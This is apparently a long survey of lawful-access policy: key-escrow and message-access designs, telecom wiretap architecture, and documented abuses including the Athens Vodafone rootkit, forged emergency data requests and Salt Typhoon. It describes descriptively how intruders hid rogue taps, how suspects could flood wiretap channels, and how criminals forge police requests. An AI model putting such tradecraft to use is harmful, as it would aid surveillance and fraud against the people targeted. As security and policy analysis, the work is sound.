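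The group agreed on eight principles for judging a design. Several resemble Savage's, such as the rule that access to one phone must not make it easier to access any other. The members added that a design must solve a problem the police can demonstrate and must not worsen racial and other disparities in policing. They also wrote nine test cases, including a spouse with a stolen phone, a corrupt employee, a hostile border service and a suspect who disables the mechanism before arrest.

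They did not conclude that any existing proposal was viable, and they disagreed about whether the law should ever require one. For messages in transit, they found no promising approach and advised governments not to pursue access, largely because of forward secrecy. The list of signatories makes this stronger evidence of expert opinion than either of the Abelson papers, whose authors had opposed escrow from the start.

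### Designs for messages

Charles Wright and Varia had already designed a way to read messages without an escrow agent. They named it after a car's crumple zone, which gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Each message key would contain a mathematical puzzle that anyone with enough computing power could solve. The police would need no help from the provider, but they would have to pay for the computation. In Monteiro's account, the designers set an entry cost of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, which only a state could afford, plus $1,000 to $1 million for each message. They based part of the puzzle on the one used in Bitcoin, which has a well-known cost to solve. Mass surveillance would be prohibitively expensive, so agencies would have to choose their targets.

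Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, call the idea theoretically elegant but doubt that it would be secure enough or satisfy the authorities. A foreign intelligence service with enough money could solve the puzzle just as a police force with a warrant could, and nobody would learn that either had done so. At the lowest rate of $1,000 a message, reading 5,000 of a suspect's messages would cost $5 million on top of the entry fee, yet a foreign service might gladly pay that rate for one message from a defence minister. Computing also gets cheaper. If the price of solving the puzzle halved every two years, a message that cost $1,000 to open today would cost about $31 in ten years. The designers could make the puzzles harder for new messages, but not for messages that had already been recorded.

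Green and his colleagues focused on preventing abuse rather than on cost. In their system, the sender's device encrypts each message as usual and also makes a second encrypted copy for the authorities. A judge must approve access, and information about the approval must appear in a public ledger. The authorities cannot decrypt their copy without cryptographic proof of that publication. The police could still read messages without the target's knowledge, but they could not conceal how much surveillance they were doing.

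One version of the system can decrypt only messages encrypted after a warrant is active, so access need not expose everything a person has ever sent, the risk that makes ordinary escrow so dangerous to forward secrecy. A second version can also decrypt older messages but is much harder to build. Neither can stop a judge and a police force from conspiring, though the ledger would record what they did. This record is a useful safeguard if the public can punish officials for what it learns, but a weak one otherwise.

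Nobody has deployed any of these designs. Lear (2025), in *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore*, notes that the literature contains a number of unused access mechanisms, and Savage calls his own work a preliminary step. Researchers disagree about whether to continue. Varia thinks more technical work might produce a solution, while Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, replies that Varia has not dealt with the underlying security risk. Others fear that the research itself helps officials claim that experts are divided.

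### Objections other than security

Most opposition to escrow rests on the claim that it would make people less safe. Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks this argument was good strategy but leaves critics without an objection if somebody designs a system that is safe enough. He also argues that it fails to explain their existing positions, since many of them accept lawful hacking as the lesser evil even though police purchases support a market in undisclosed flaws and thieves have stolen data from the companies that sell the tools. Monteiro imagines a law that requires something like Savage's scheme and bans the police from buying hacking tools. Users might end up safer overall, and on a pure security view the law would then count as a gain for privacy, even though it put a police access mechanism in everyone's phone.

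Monteiro admits that nobody can calculate the balance of risks on which his example depends, but his argument requires only that the example be possible. The argument also has some practical relevance. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a decryption requirement because of the danger to all users, and Monteiro cites a commentator who thinks the judgment leaves room for a method that avoids this danger.

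Monteiro does not fully explain what is missing, but he notes that every one of these systems would apply to people whom nobody suspects of anything and would shift power towards the state even if no intruder ever got in. Critics who share that concern would have reason to oppose even a flawless design, but they would have to base their objection on the proper limits of government, a subject on which cryptographers have no special authority.

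## How network wiretaps work, and how they have been abused

Telephone carriers have had built-in wiretap functions for decades, and intruders have already abused them, whereas much of the argument about key escrow rests on forecasts. In Athens in 2004, somebody switched on the interception functions in a carrier's equipment and used them to spy on the prime minister. In a break-in that Google disclosed in 2010, hackers reached its records of surveillance orders. Criminals who forge emergency data requests don't need to break into a company's systems. Researchers have also found serious flaws in two published wiretap designs, though without evidence that anyone had exploited them.

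### From court order to police monitor

3GPP (2025), the partnership of standards bodies that writes the technical rules for mobile networks, publishes a model of a lawful interception system. Equipment varies between carriers, and American carriers have used their own standard, but most systems carry out a wiretap in similar stages. Suppose a court allows the police to tap a suspect's mobile phone for thirty days.

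The carrier receives the order on paper or electronically. An employee checks it, then enters the suspect's phone number and the dates of the tap into the administration function (ADMF). One part of the ADMF keeps the master list of taps, and another, the provisioning function, sends instructions to the rest of the system.

The instructions go to points of interception (POIs), which sit inside the equipment that handles calls, texts and internet traffic. When the suspect makes a call, the POI lets it through as usual and sends a copy to another part of the carrier's network. Networks change while a tap is running, so a separate component notifies the provisioning function when equipment leaves service or moves, according to iTecSpec's *LI interfaces*, a reprint of part of the standard.

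The mediation and delivery function (MDF) then converts the copies into a form that police equipment can read. iTecSpec's *Functional entities* describes two versions. MDF2 produces records about the communication, such as who called whom and when, and MDF3 produces the content. Each can deliver to several agencies at once. If the police have authority only for call records, the carrier can leave MDF3 out.

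The last stage is the handover interface, where data passes from the carrier to the agency's monitoring facility. 3GPP gives this interface three ports: HI1 for administrative information, HI2 for call records and HI3 for content. Everything before the handover, including the list of targets, is on the carrier's side, so the state relies on a private company to protect some of its most sensitive secrets.

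| Stage | Name in 3GPP's model | What an intruder there could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | HI1 | Names of targets and, at worst, a way to submit a false order |
| The carrier sets up the tap | ADMF | The full list of targets, and the power to start or stop taps across the network |
| Network equipment copies the traffic | POI | The traffic of anyone whose calls pass through that equipment, with no entry in the master list |
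| The carrier formats the copies | MDF | Calls and call records of the people under surveillance |
| The agency receives them | HI2, HI3 and the monitoring facility | The same material for one agency's targets, possibly from several carriers |

An intruder who can only read what passes through the mediation function can spy only on people the police are already tapping. An intruder who controls the administration function or a point of interception can choose new victims. A tap started in the administration function leaves an entry that an honest employee might notice. A tap started directly in the network equipment leaves no such entry, but carriers can look for it by comparing the master list with the taps the equipment is running, since any tap without a matching order is a mistake or a crime.

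The carrier's list can also reveal more than any one agency's. Several agencies may be tapping the same person, and 3GPP requires that carriers be able to keep those taps strictly separate. A local police force might not know that an intelligence service is listening to the same phone, but an intruder with the carrier's list would know about both.

### The Athens affair

The best-documented abuse of a wiretap function took place at Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile carrier. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs it from parliamentary testimony and technical records. Intruders tapped about 100 phones from August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, until March 2005. The victims included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and a US embassy employee.

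The Swedish company Ericsson made Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls, and supplied lawful interception in two parts. Software inside the switch copied calls and sent them to a police line, like a point of interception in 3GPP's model. A separate management program, similar to the model's administration function, let employees enter court orders and kept a list of them. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but the switch upgrade it installed in early 2003 included the copying software. The network could therefore tap calls, even though Vodafone had no normal way to start or track a tap.

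The intruders planted the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code, which altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 modules in the switch's software and operated the copying function directly. When a victim made or received a call, the switch sent a duplicate to one of 14 "shadow" mobile phones, where the intruders could listen and probably record. The code also sent the victims' locations to the intruders by text message. Encryption did not protect the victims because mobile networks encrypted calls over the air but not in the core of the network.

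The intruders carefully hid what they had done. They stored the tapped numbers in a part of memory hidden from the rest of the switch, and they changed the commands that technicians used to list running programs. They probably also falsified the checks that technicians made before an upgrade. A back door let them return and change the list of tapped numbers without leaving a trace in the log. Security experts call software that conceals itself like this a rootkit, and Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier one on a special-purpose system such as a telephone switch.

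The intruders were discovered because they updated their code on 24 January 2005 and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into the resulting error reports, and Ericsson's investigators found the list of tapped numbers, and then the code, in routine copies of the switch's memory. They alerted Vodafone on 4 March. Four days later, Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove the software. The removal almost certainly warned the intruders, and investigators lost the chance to locate the shadow phones while they were in use. On 9 March the company's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died in an apparent suicide. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no established connection between his death and the wiretaps.

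Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence. It had kept the switches' transaction logs for only five days because it needed the storage space for billing data. In July 2005 it upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the switches and wiped their records, and it later destroyed the visitors' books for the period when the intruders changed their code. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. Suspicion fell on Vodafone's employees, on a Greek contractor that had written much of Ericsson's switch software, and on American intelligence agencies, but Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible or even whether the intruders had inside help.

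According to *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007), the security researcher Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception interfaces invite abuse. Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but put more emphasis on logs and procedures. The facts support both views. Intruders who could rewrite a telephone switch's software might have managed to tap calls without Ericsson's copying software, but they would have had to write their own and keep it from disrupting the network. Better record-keeping could have exposed them sooner. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest, for example, that a statistical analysis of call records might have shown that calls to the shadow phones coincided with the victims' calls.

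It is less clear that the management program would have helped. With it, Vodafone could have checked the taps registered in each switch against the court orders it had entered. But the intruders had kept their numbers out of the official register, so the check might well have found nothing wrong. A legal requirement for an employee to approve each tap, such as the one in CALEA, would not have stopped these taps either, because they bypassed the employees.

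Athens is an imperfect example for critics of mandates because the Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, after Vodafone had removed the rogue software. Ericsson had included the copying function in Vodafone's upgrade, probably because carriers elsewhere needed it. One country's mandate can therefore create a risk in another, even for a carrier that has never asked for the function.

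Vodafone's equipment may not have been unusually weak. In his lecture slides *Lawful Hacking*, Bellovin (2013) says that the NSA found security problems in every CALEA-compliant telephone switch it tested. He also mentions a larger but less publicised abuse in Italy, and rumours that Russian criminals had broken into American wiretap interfaces to spy on the police. The NSA finding is worrying, but his slide does not give the number of switches or the severity of the problems, some of which may have been minor. Other carriers also had some protection because the Athens intruders needed detailed knowledge of one manufacturer's software, and few people had such knowledge.

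### Suspects who could blind a wiretap

The Athens intruders wiretapped people who should not have been under surveillance. In *Can They Hear Me Now*, Sherr, Shah and colleagues (2009) investigated whether the target of a lawful wiretap could stop it from working. They studied J-STD-025, the industry standard that most American carriers followed to comply with CALEA, and described their work as the first public security analysis of it.

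The standard is structured much like 3GPP's model. Access points in the network send copies to a delivery function at the carrier, which passes them to a collection function at the police agency. One line to the agency, the call data channel, carries records of events such as the start and end of each call. Other lines carry the sound or data. Sherr and colleagues found that a suspect could generate enough spurious events to fill the call data channel without noticeably disrupting their own service.

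Several design choices made this possible. The highest capacity the standard recommended for the channel was 64 kilobits per second, about enough for one ordinary telephone call, and reporting an event could use much more capacity than the event itself used on the suspect's connection. Engineers had planned for customers making an average number of calls, but mobile internet and internet telephony had since given customers far more capacity. When the channel was full, the system discarded further records without warning. The records also had no serial numbers, so police might not notice that any were missing.

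If a record was lost, the police could miss a whole conversation, because their recording equipment relied on the call data channel to signal when a call began. A suspect could also disrupt taps on other people, since an agency's targets at the same switch shared the channel. Unlike encryption, exploiting this flaw could also hide who had called whom, and it required no help from the person at the other end. Another weakness let a suspect cast doubt on when intercepted internet traffic had been sent, which might make the traffic harder to use as evidence in court.

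Police agencies do not disclose how they set up their wiretaps, so Sherr and colleagues could not test a real one. They measured what ordinary phone and internet customers could do and compared it with the most generous setup the standard recommended. Their results are good evidence of a flaw in the standard, but they do not show how often a real suspect could have exploited it. A carrier or agency might have installed more capacity than the standard recommended, although the researchers warned that bottlenecks inside the carrier's network would be harder to remove. Networks have also changed a great deal since 2009.

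The same group had earlier found that suspects could also interfere with the older devices that police attached to their telephone lines. The group expected CALEA systems to do better because these kept the control signals separate from the sound of the call, but concluded that the newer technology was probably easier to manipulate. Carriers had little reason to look for such problems themselves, because CALEA treats a carrier that follows the industry standard as having met its legal duty.

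*Accountable Wiretapping*, by Bates, Butler and colleagues, identifies two assumptions behind many CALEA systems: that the people who operate a wiretap are trustworthy, and that its target will not try to evade it. A wiretap can harm the public if its operators abuse it, and can fail the police if its target evades it. The flaws that Sherr and colleagues found concerned evasion. They did not let outsiders start a tap or listen to calls, so they should not count as evidence that mandated access lets spies in. But they suggest that governments had required carriers to build these systems without checking very carefully how well they worked.

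### Cisco's published design

In 2004 Cisco, which makes routers that direct internet traffic, published its architecture for lawful interception. Tom Cross, who managed a security research team at IBM, examined the design in 2010 and found six weaknesses, according to Route Fifty's *Lawful wiretap interfaces are vulnerable to unlawful exploits* (2010). He thought that none was likely to be serious on its own, but that together they could let criminals eavesdrop on internet traffic.

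The router's main weakness was how it checked whether an instruction to start a tap was genuine. An attacker could obtain the credentials or forge the instruction, and have the copied traffic sent unencrypted to any destination. The system also kept no audit trail, so the carrier might never learn of the tap. In 3GPP's terms, the weak point was the connection that carries orders to the point of interception. An intruder who exploited it would have had roughly the same power as the Athens intruders, without rewriting the equipment's software.

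Cross called the attack "pretty practical" but did not report a real case of it. Cisco had fixed at least some of the weaknesses by the time he spoke. A company spokeswoman said Cisco had corrected the problems in its own products and welcomed the analysis, since it had published the design for others to review.

Cross chose Cisco because, as far as he knew, no other company had made its design public. Black Hat's *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), the summary of his conference talk, describes most interception technology as proprietary and difficult for outsiders to review. According to OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010), he believed other companies' systems had similar vulnerabilities. He couldn't check this, but the NSA's results with telephone switches make his guess more plausible.

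Publishing a design also helps attackers, who no longer have to work it out for themselves. Cross still thought Cisco had done the right thing, and the outcome supports him, because an outsider found the problems and the company fixed them. Secrecy did not protect the Clipper chip or stop the Athens intruders from mastering Ericsson's switches. Openness matters even more when many carriers depend on one design. Cisco intended its architecture for service providers in many countries, so a flaw could have affected all of them.

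### Google's records of surveillance orders

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, but it did not mention that they had reached a database of court orders for surveillance of its users. The Washington Post revealed this in May 2013, in a story that The Japan Times carried as *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013). Current and former American officials said the database held years of information about surveillance targets. The hackers apparently wanted to know which Chinese agents in the United States were under investigation.

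A Microsoft official had described the same motive a month earlier, saying that hackers who targeted his company at about the same time were looking for accounts under government surveillance. Hot Air's *Chinese breach of Google in 2010 exposed counter-espionage data* (2013) quotes him as calling this "brilliant counterintelligence". A spy service that wants to know whether the FBI has discovered its agents could try to break into the FBI, which is presumably difficult, or into a company that has received the court orders.

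The damage is hard to judge. The officials did not know how much the hackers had learned, though they thought China stood to gain valuable intelligence. The Chinese government denied any involvement in hacking. The Hacker News (2013) reported that an FBI investigation found no evidence that anyone had used the information to harm national security. That finding is only mildly reassuring, because if a spy learned from the list that he was under surveillance and stopped using his Gmail account, investigators might never find out why.

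The reports describe hackers gaining access to Google's records, but not intercepting anyone's email through a surveillance function. Any company that regularly answers court orders needs some record of them, so databases like Google's would remain even if every access mandate, such as CALEA, were repealed. A mandate adds to the danger when it puts these records close to equipment that can intercept calls. This combination became a serious concern in 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into American carriers.

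### Forged emergency requests

Police sometimes need information faster than a court can act, for instance when someone has threatened suicide or kidnapped a child. They can then send a company an emergency data request, which asks for the information at once and bypasses some of the usual checks. American law permits companies to answer such requests but doesn't oblige them to. The information is usually an account holder's name, address, phone number or similar records.

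Criminals began sending these requests too. Krebs on Security (2022) described how hackers took over the email accounts of police departments and government agencies, then asked phone companies, internet providers and social media firms for customer data, claiming that somebody's life was at stake. In 2021 and 2022, hackers linked to Lapsus$ used this method to get data from Apple, Meta and Discord. Some criminals used the data for financial fraud. Others used it to pressure women and minors into sending sexual images, according to Engadget's *Hackers are reportedly using emergency data requests to extort women and minors*.

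By 2024, criminals were selling help with this method. That November, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies about a rise in posts about such requests on criminal forums. One seller offered $100 lessons in writing the requests. Another claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries, and a third offered government email addresses together with stolen subpoenas for buyers to copy. The sellers may have exaggerated, but the FBI considered it likely that they were breaking into government accounts.

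Companies sometimes catch a forgery. In March 2024, someone sent PayPal a false request for international legal assistance in a child-trafficking investigation. The request included a case number and a legal citation, but PayPal refused it. Other criminals told companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the companies sent the data immediately. When such a message is genuine, an employee's hesitation could lead to someone's death, so the pressure to comply is strong.

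The large number of agencies makes the problem worse, because a criminal needs to get into only one of them. Take the 17,000 or so American agencies of the late 1990s and suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an email account. The expected number of agencies with a hijacked account is then

17,000 × 0.001 = 17 a year.

If every agency became ten times as secure, the chance that at least one would lose an account in a given year would still be

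1 − (1 − 0.0001)^17,000 ≈ 82%,

assuming that the break-ins were independent. A company that also answers foreign police has many more accounts to worry about.

In September 2026, for example, the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who used a government agency's email account. Martin (2026) reported in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* that the targets appear to have been wealthy customers, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. Notices to customers listed passport copies, identity-verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories, including Bitcoin activity. Revolut said that only a limited number of its more than 80 million customers were affected. An account on the messaging app Telegram claimed responsibility and posted images suggesting that the email came from an Italian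 government domain, but Italian authorities did not respond to Martin's questions.

The message to Revolut came from a genuine government domain and passed the technical checks for forged email, according to International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026). Those checks can confirm that a message came through a domain's authorised mail system, but not that a police officer sent it. The more a company collects about its customers, the more it can disclose in response to a fraudulent request. One of the victims, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Marc Zeller, was especially angry because Revolut had recently told him to provide a lot of personal information or lose his account.

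These criminals abused the procedure by which companies answer the authorities, and they got stored records rather than live calls. None of them had to touch a wiretap system or defeat any encryption. Stronger passwords and login checks at police agencies would make accounts harder to hijack, and the FBI recommends both. It also advises companies to look for doctored signatures and legal citations from the wrong country, and to contact the sender and the originating authority when in doubt. A reply to a hijacked account would only reach the criminal, so the company should call the agency on a number it has found independently. Calling would expose many forgeries, but it would also delay the response to a real kidnapping, and emergency requests exist to avoid that delay.

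## Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap systems

In autumn 2024, Americans learned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into some of the country's largest telephone and internet companies and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Microsoft researchers had named the group Salt Typhoon. Opponents of CALEA had warned of such a break-in for decades, and several immediately blamed the law. Officials have since said a good deal about what the hackers took but less about how they got in, on which much of the argument over CALEA depends.

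### What the hackers took

A senior FBI official said in a December 2024 briefing that investigators had started work in late spring or early summer, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the break-ins in September. In early October, it added that the hackers had penetrated AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and might have been inside wiretap systems for months, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*. Later that month, the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that they were investigating. They said the FBI had spotted the activity and that they had then notified the companies.

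On 13 November, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

That last phrase could mean the names of people under surveillance, the calls and records that carriers had collected for the police, or both. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, was more definite in her June 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Foreign Influence on Americans’ Data Through the CLOUD Act* (2025). She said the hackers reached the databases that carriers used for wiretaps, so the Chinese government could learn which of its spies the United States was watching. This is plausible because, according to the FBI official,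 CALEA systems handle some orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreign governments and their agents. The official declined to say which of the systems under that act the hackers had accessed.

By December 2024, the press had reported that the hackers had accessed the communications of about 150 people, including people connected to Donald Trump. Landau also lists members of Kamala Harris's campaign and of Congress. The call records covered far more people, millions by her account. These records could help China profile journalists who may one day work in Beijing, or emigrants who still have family in China.

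The November statement gives no date for the first break-in, and it may be hard to establish one. Nextgov reported that many of the breached systems did not keep proper logs of device activity. It is also unclear whether the intrusions have ended. In December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA said officials could not be certain they had evicted the hackers, and in October 2025 the FCC wrote that attackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities.

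Counts of the victims differ, partly because they cover different groups. The FCC, drawing on reports from January 2025 and earlier, counted at least eight American communications companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. Defense One (2025) counted at least nine American telecom providers, as did *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, November 2026). Nextgov counted about 80 providers, including foreign ones. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies and adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream to the named victims. Nine is therefore a reasonable minimum for large American carriers, but probably far too low for the whole campaign.

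### How they reached the wiretap systems

The December briefing is the best public evidence on whether the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The FBI official said the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment, but it was not necessarily their first point of entry in all cases. At two companies, forensic analysis showed that they explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it. The official described wiretap systems as one of several targets in a campaign with "much broader" aims.

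At those two companies, then, the hackers reached the wiretap system after they had already broken in. The official's wording doesn't rule out that they entered through the wiretap system somewhere else, but the official described no such case. This account warrants some caution because the official spoke anonymously and works for an agency that relies on CALEA. But the technical findings support it. American and allied agencies saw the hackers repeatedly target features specific to Cisco's network equipment, which fits the FCC's account of known, avoidable flaws.

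Another suspected way in was Signalling System 7 (SS7), an old set of rules that telephone networks use to exchange information about calls. In 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned that outsiders could exploit SS7 and a related system to compromise American networks from anywhere in the world. CISA withheld the report for four years, until the privacy group EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not use SS7 to get into American networks, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

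Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. If the former officials are right, repairs to SS7 alone would not have prevented the hacks. General standards for passwords and software updates might have, but Congress could have known without the report that carriers should install updates.

A House investigation found another weakness in the supervision of American networks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One company's network appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This suggests that the company may have taken part, but the route alone does not establish it, because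 internet traffic crosses many companies' networks.

### How much blame CALEA deserves

CALEA could have contributed to the breach even if no hacker entered through a wiretap system. Landau argues that the law put a dangerous function inside networks that were already hard to secure. JED (2025), a defence electronics magazine, summarises her as saying that the hackers exploited vulnerabilities that "stem directly" from CALEA. In her written testimony to Congress, she said more cautiously that Salt Typhoon took advantage of long-known insecurities in telecommunications networks, and that it illustrates the risk of mandates that create more of them.

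Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said that hostile states systematically target wiretapping equipment, "because why wouldn't they?" That fits Blaze's claim, reported in The Washington Times, that CALEA made the hack possible. Wyden, a critic of government surveillance, has instead emphasised that the carriers failed to take standard security measures and that federal agencies failed to hold them to account.

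These explanations are compatible, but they apply to different parts of the loss.

| What the hackers took | What CALEA probably contributed | Would end-to-end encryption have hidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' call records | Little, since carriers keep such records for billing anyway | No |
| Private communications of a limited number of people | Unknown, but a great deal if the hackers used the wiretap function to copy them | Yes, for messages and calls in apps that use it |
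| Information covered by court orders | A good deal, since carriers built systems to comply with the law and this information passes through them | Only the content of encrypted conversations, not the names of the targets |

The second row matters most for Blaze's claim. If the hackers made a carrier's wiretap system copy a politician's calls, as the Athens intruders had done with the prime minister's, then they used a tool that CALEA requires carriers to have. The law contributed much less if they copied the calls with ordinary network equipment. The FBI and CISA did not say in November 2024 which method the hackers had used.

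T-Mobile's experience supports Wyden's explanation. The company has the same duties under CALEA as its competitors, so the mandate cannot explain why some of them fared so much worse. T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach by detecting the hackers early, according to SC Media. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. T-Mobile's success does not prove that the others could have done the same, since the hackers may have tried harder elsewhere.

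Landau also cites earlier evidence against CALEA. She told the subcommittee that she had heard in 2016 that American intelligence agencies knew of other break-ins to CALEA and similar systems. According to Landau, Dickie George, a former technical director of the NSA, told her in 2011 that every CALEA-compliant switch the agency tested had a security flaw. Both accounts come from people in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check them. Landau says that the danger of built-in access "is not a mathematical theorem", and she bases her case on the complexity it adds, much as the critics of key escrow did.

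The evidence does not show that CALEA caused the break-ins. Spies who wanted politicians' calls and millions of call records had ample reason to attack these carriers even without the law, and at two companies they got in by a route other than the wiretap systems. But the law probably made the break-ins more damaging, because the hackers also found information about court-ordered surveillance.

### Official advice to encrypt

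On 3 December 2024 the FBI, the NSA, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance for the engineers who run communications networks. CISA (2024) presented it as a response to the Chinese compromise of major telecommunications providers around the world. Much of it was standard advice, such as using stronger passwords, managing equipment over a separate network and logging blocked connections. The agencies also told engineers to ensure that "traffic is end-to-end encrypted to the maximum extent possible".

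The FBI had spent a decade asking technology companies for a way into encrypted data, so its signature on this advice was striking. Landau called the recommendation a notable change in American policy, but she overstated its effect when she said that the debate over widespread public use of end-to-end encryption was now settled. The recommendation appears in a technical guide for network engineers, and Landau acknowledged in a footnote that the FBI's website still asked for encryption that lets companies provide readable content when a court orders it. She also noted that Britain, a close intelligence partner of the countries that signed, was an outlier. She was testifying at a hearing on a reported British order for access to Apple users' encrypted cloud backups.

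Landau's claim about how well encryption worked is better supported. She told Congress that the hackers could not read messages sent through WhatsApp, Signal or iMessage, because those services encrypt them end to end. Ordinary phone calls and text messages do not have this protection, and it does not hide call records, which were most of what the hackers stole. It also does not protect a user whose phone the hackers have already compromised.

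### The FCC's security rule and its reversal

In January 2025 the FCC tried to use CALEA to improve carriers' security. Section 105, which also requires an employee to start each tap, obliges carriers to ensure that interception within their switching premises happens only with lawful authorisation. The commission, then chaired by Jessica Rosenworcel, read this as a duty to keep out everyone without authorisation, including foreign hackers. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) describes the decision as an explicit response to Salt Typhoon.

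The commission said that carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic practices such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, and limiting each employee's access by role. A carrier that left known flaws unrepaired would also appear to fall short. The measures had to cover the whole company because an intruder could start in an office computer or a supplier's system and work towards the surveillance equipment, much as the hackers had moved through the two networks the FBI official described. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of companies, including broadcasters and satellite providers, to maintain cybersecurity plans.

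Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and EPIC opposed them. On 20 November 2025 the commission rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules. TechSpot reports that the vote was 2–1 along party lines. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, was now chairman. The FCC (2025) called the ruling "unlawful and ineffective" and said that carriers had strengthened their security after months of discussions with the agency.

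A draft that the FCC published three weeks before the vote gives the legal reasons in detail:

- The commission can make rules under CALEA and enforce those rules, but it cannot directly enforce the statute. It therefore should not have announced a new duty without first adopting rules and taking public comment.
- Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's switching premises, while the ruling covered the carrier's whole network.
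- Courts have generally held that "interception" means acquiring a communication while it is in transit. The security measures in the ruling would also have protected stored data, which goes beyond that meaning.

The argument about switching premises is strong because Congress put those words in the law. The argument about interception is less convincing because section 105 also mentions access to call-identifying information, and the draft does not explain why its narrow reading of "interception" should determine what that phrase covers.

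According to the draft, the January ruling imposed the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and gave no guidance about which flaws to fix first. A small rural carrier might reasonably make that complaint. But the draft also calls the ruling a poor response to the threat, even though it blames the break-ins on known flaws and avoidable weaknesses. The measures sought in the ruling included repairing known flaws and replacing default passwords.

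The FCC preferred voluntary cooperation. Carriers had agreed to install security updates faster, review who had access to their systems, search more actively for intruders and share more information with the government and one another. These steps are sensible, but the draft's main evidence for them is a letter from lawyers for the associations that had asked for the reversal. Some carriers also face state security laws, and public companies must disclose serious incidents to investors. CALEA still requires a carrier to have a wiretap capability, but since the reversal the FCC no longer reads it as requiring the carrier to secure the rest of its network.

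### The breach of the FBI's own network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from one of its own systems. The system was unclassified but held personal information about people under investigation and the results of surveillance orders, according to a notice to Congress that the Associated Press obtained and Newsday published. Some of these results came from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone line dials. The bureau uses the system to manage wiretaps and intelligence surveillance warrants, according to CNN's report *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues).

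Justice Department officials decided on 23 March that the breach was a "major incident" under a 2014 law on the security of government computers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The FBI said the intruder gained access through a third party, in a statement quoted in The Hill's *FBI labels data breach ‘major incident,’ notifies Congress* (2026). The statement did not name a culprit or mention Salt Typhoon.

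On this evidence, the breach was separate from the carrier break-ins. It affected the FBI's own network, and the bureau detected it more than a year after those break-ins became public. The same group could still have been responsible for both.

Better security at the carriers would not have protected data that the FBI already held. Pen-register results can be useful to a spy even without recorded conversations, because they can reveal whose phone the bureau is monitoring. Repealing CALEA would not remove this risk, or the similar risk to Google's records of surveillance orders.

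## Encryption weakened by rule or by design

The hackers who reached American wiretap systems had to break into a network first, but anyone who can record weakly encrypted traffic can try to decrypt it without breaking in. In the 1990s, American export rules put weak encryption into ordinary web software. The ciphers that European experts designed for mobile phones and police radios were far weaker than their key lengths suggested. The NSA later promoted a random-number generator that appears to have had a backdoor. Researchers have since examined all of these systems, so the technical details are better understood than the motives behind them.

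### Key length and the cost of a search

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Removing 8 bits makes the search 256 times shorter, and removing 48 makes it about 280 trillion times shorter.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, needed about 52 seconds to try all 2^32 keys of a weakened radio cipher on one graphics card. At the same speed, longer keys would take:

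| Key length | Time to try every key on one card |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 52 seconds |
| 40 bits | 3.7 hours |
| 56 bits | 28 years |
| 64 bits | 7,100 years |
| 80 bits | 460 million years |

The times are only a rough guide, since some ciphers are slower to test than others and an attacker can use many cards. A thousand cards would test all the 56-bit keys in ten days.

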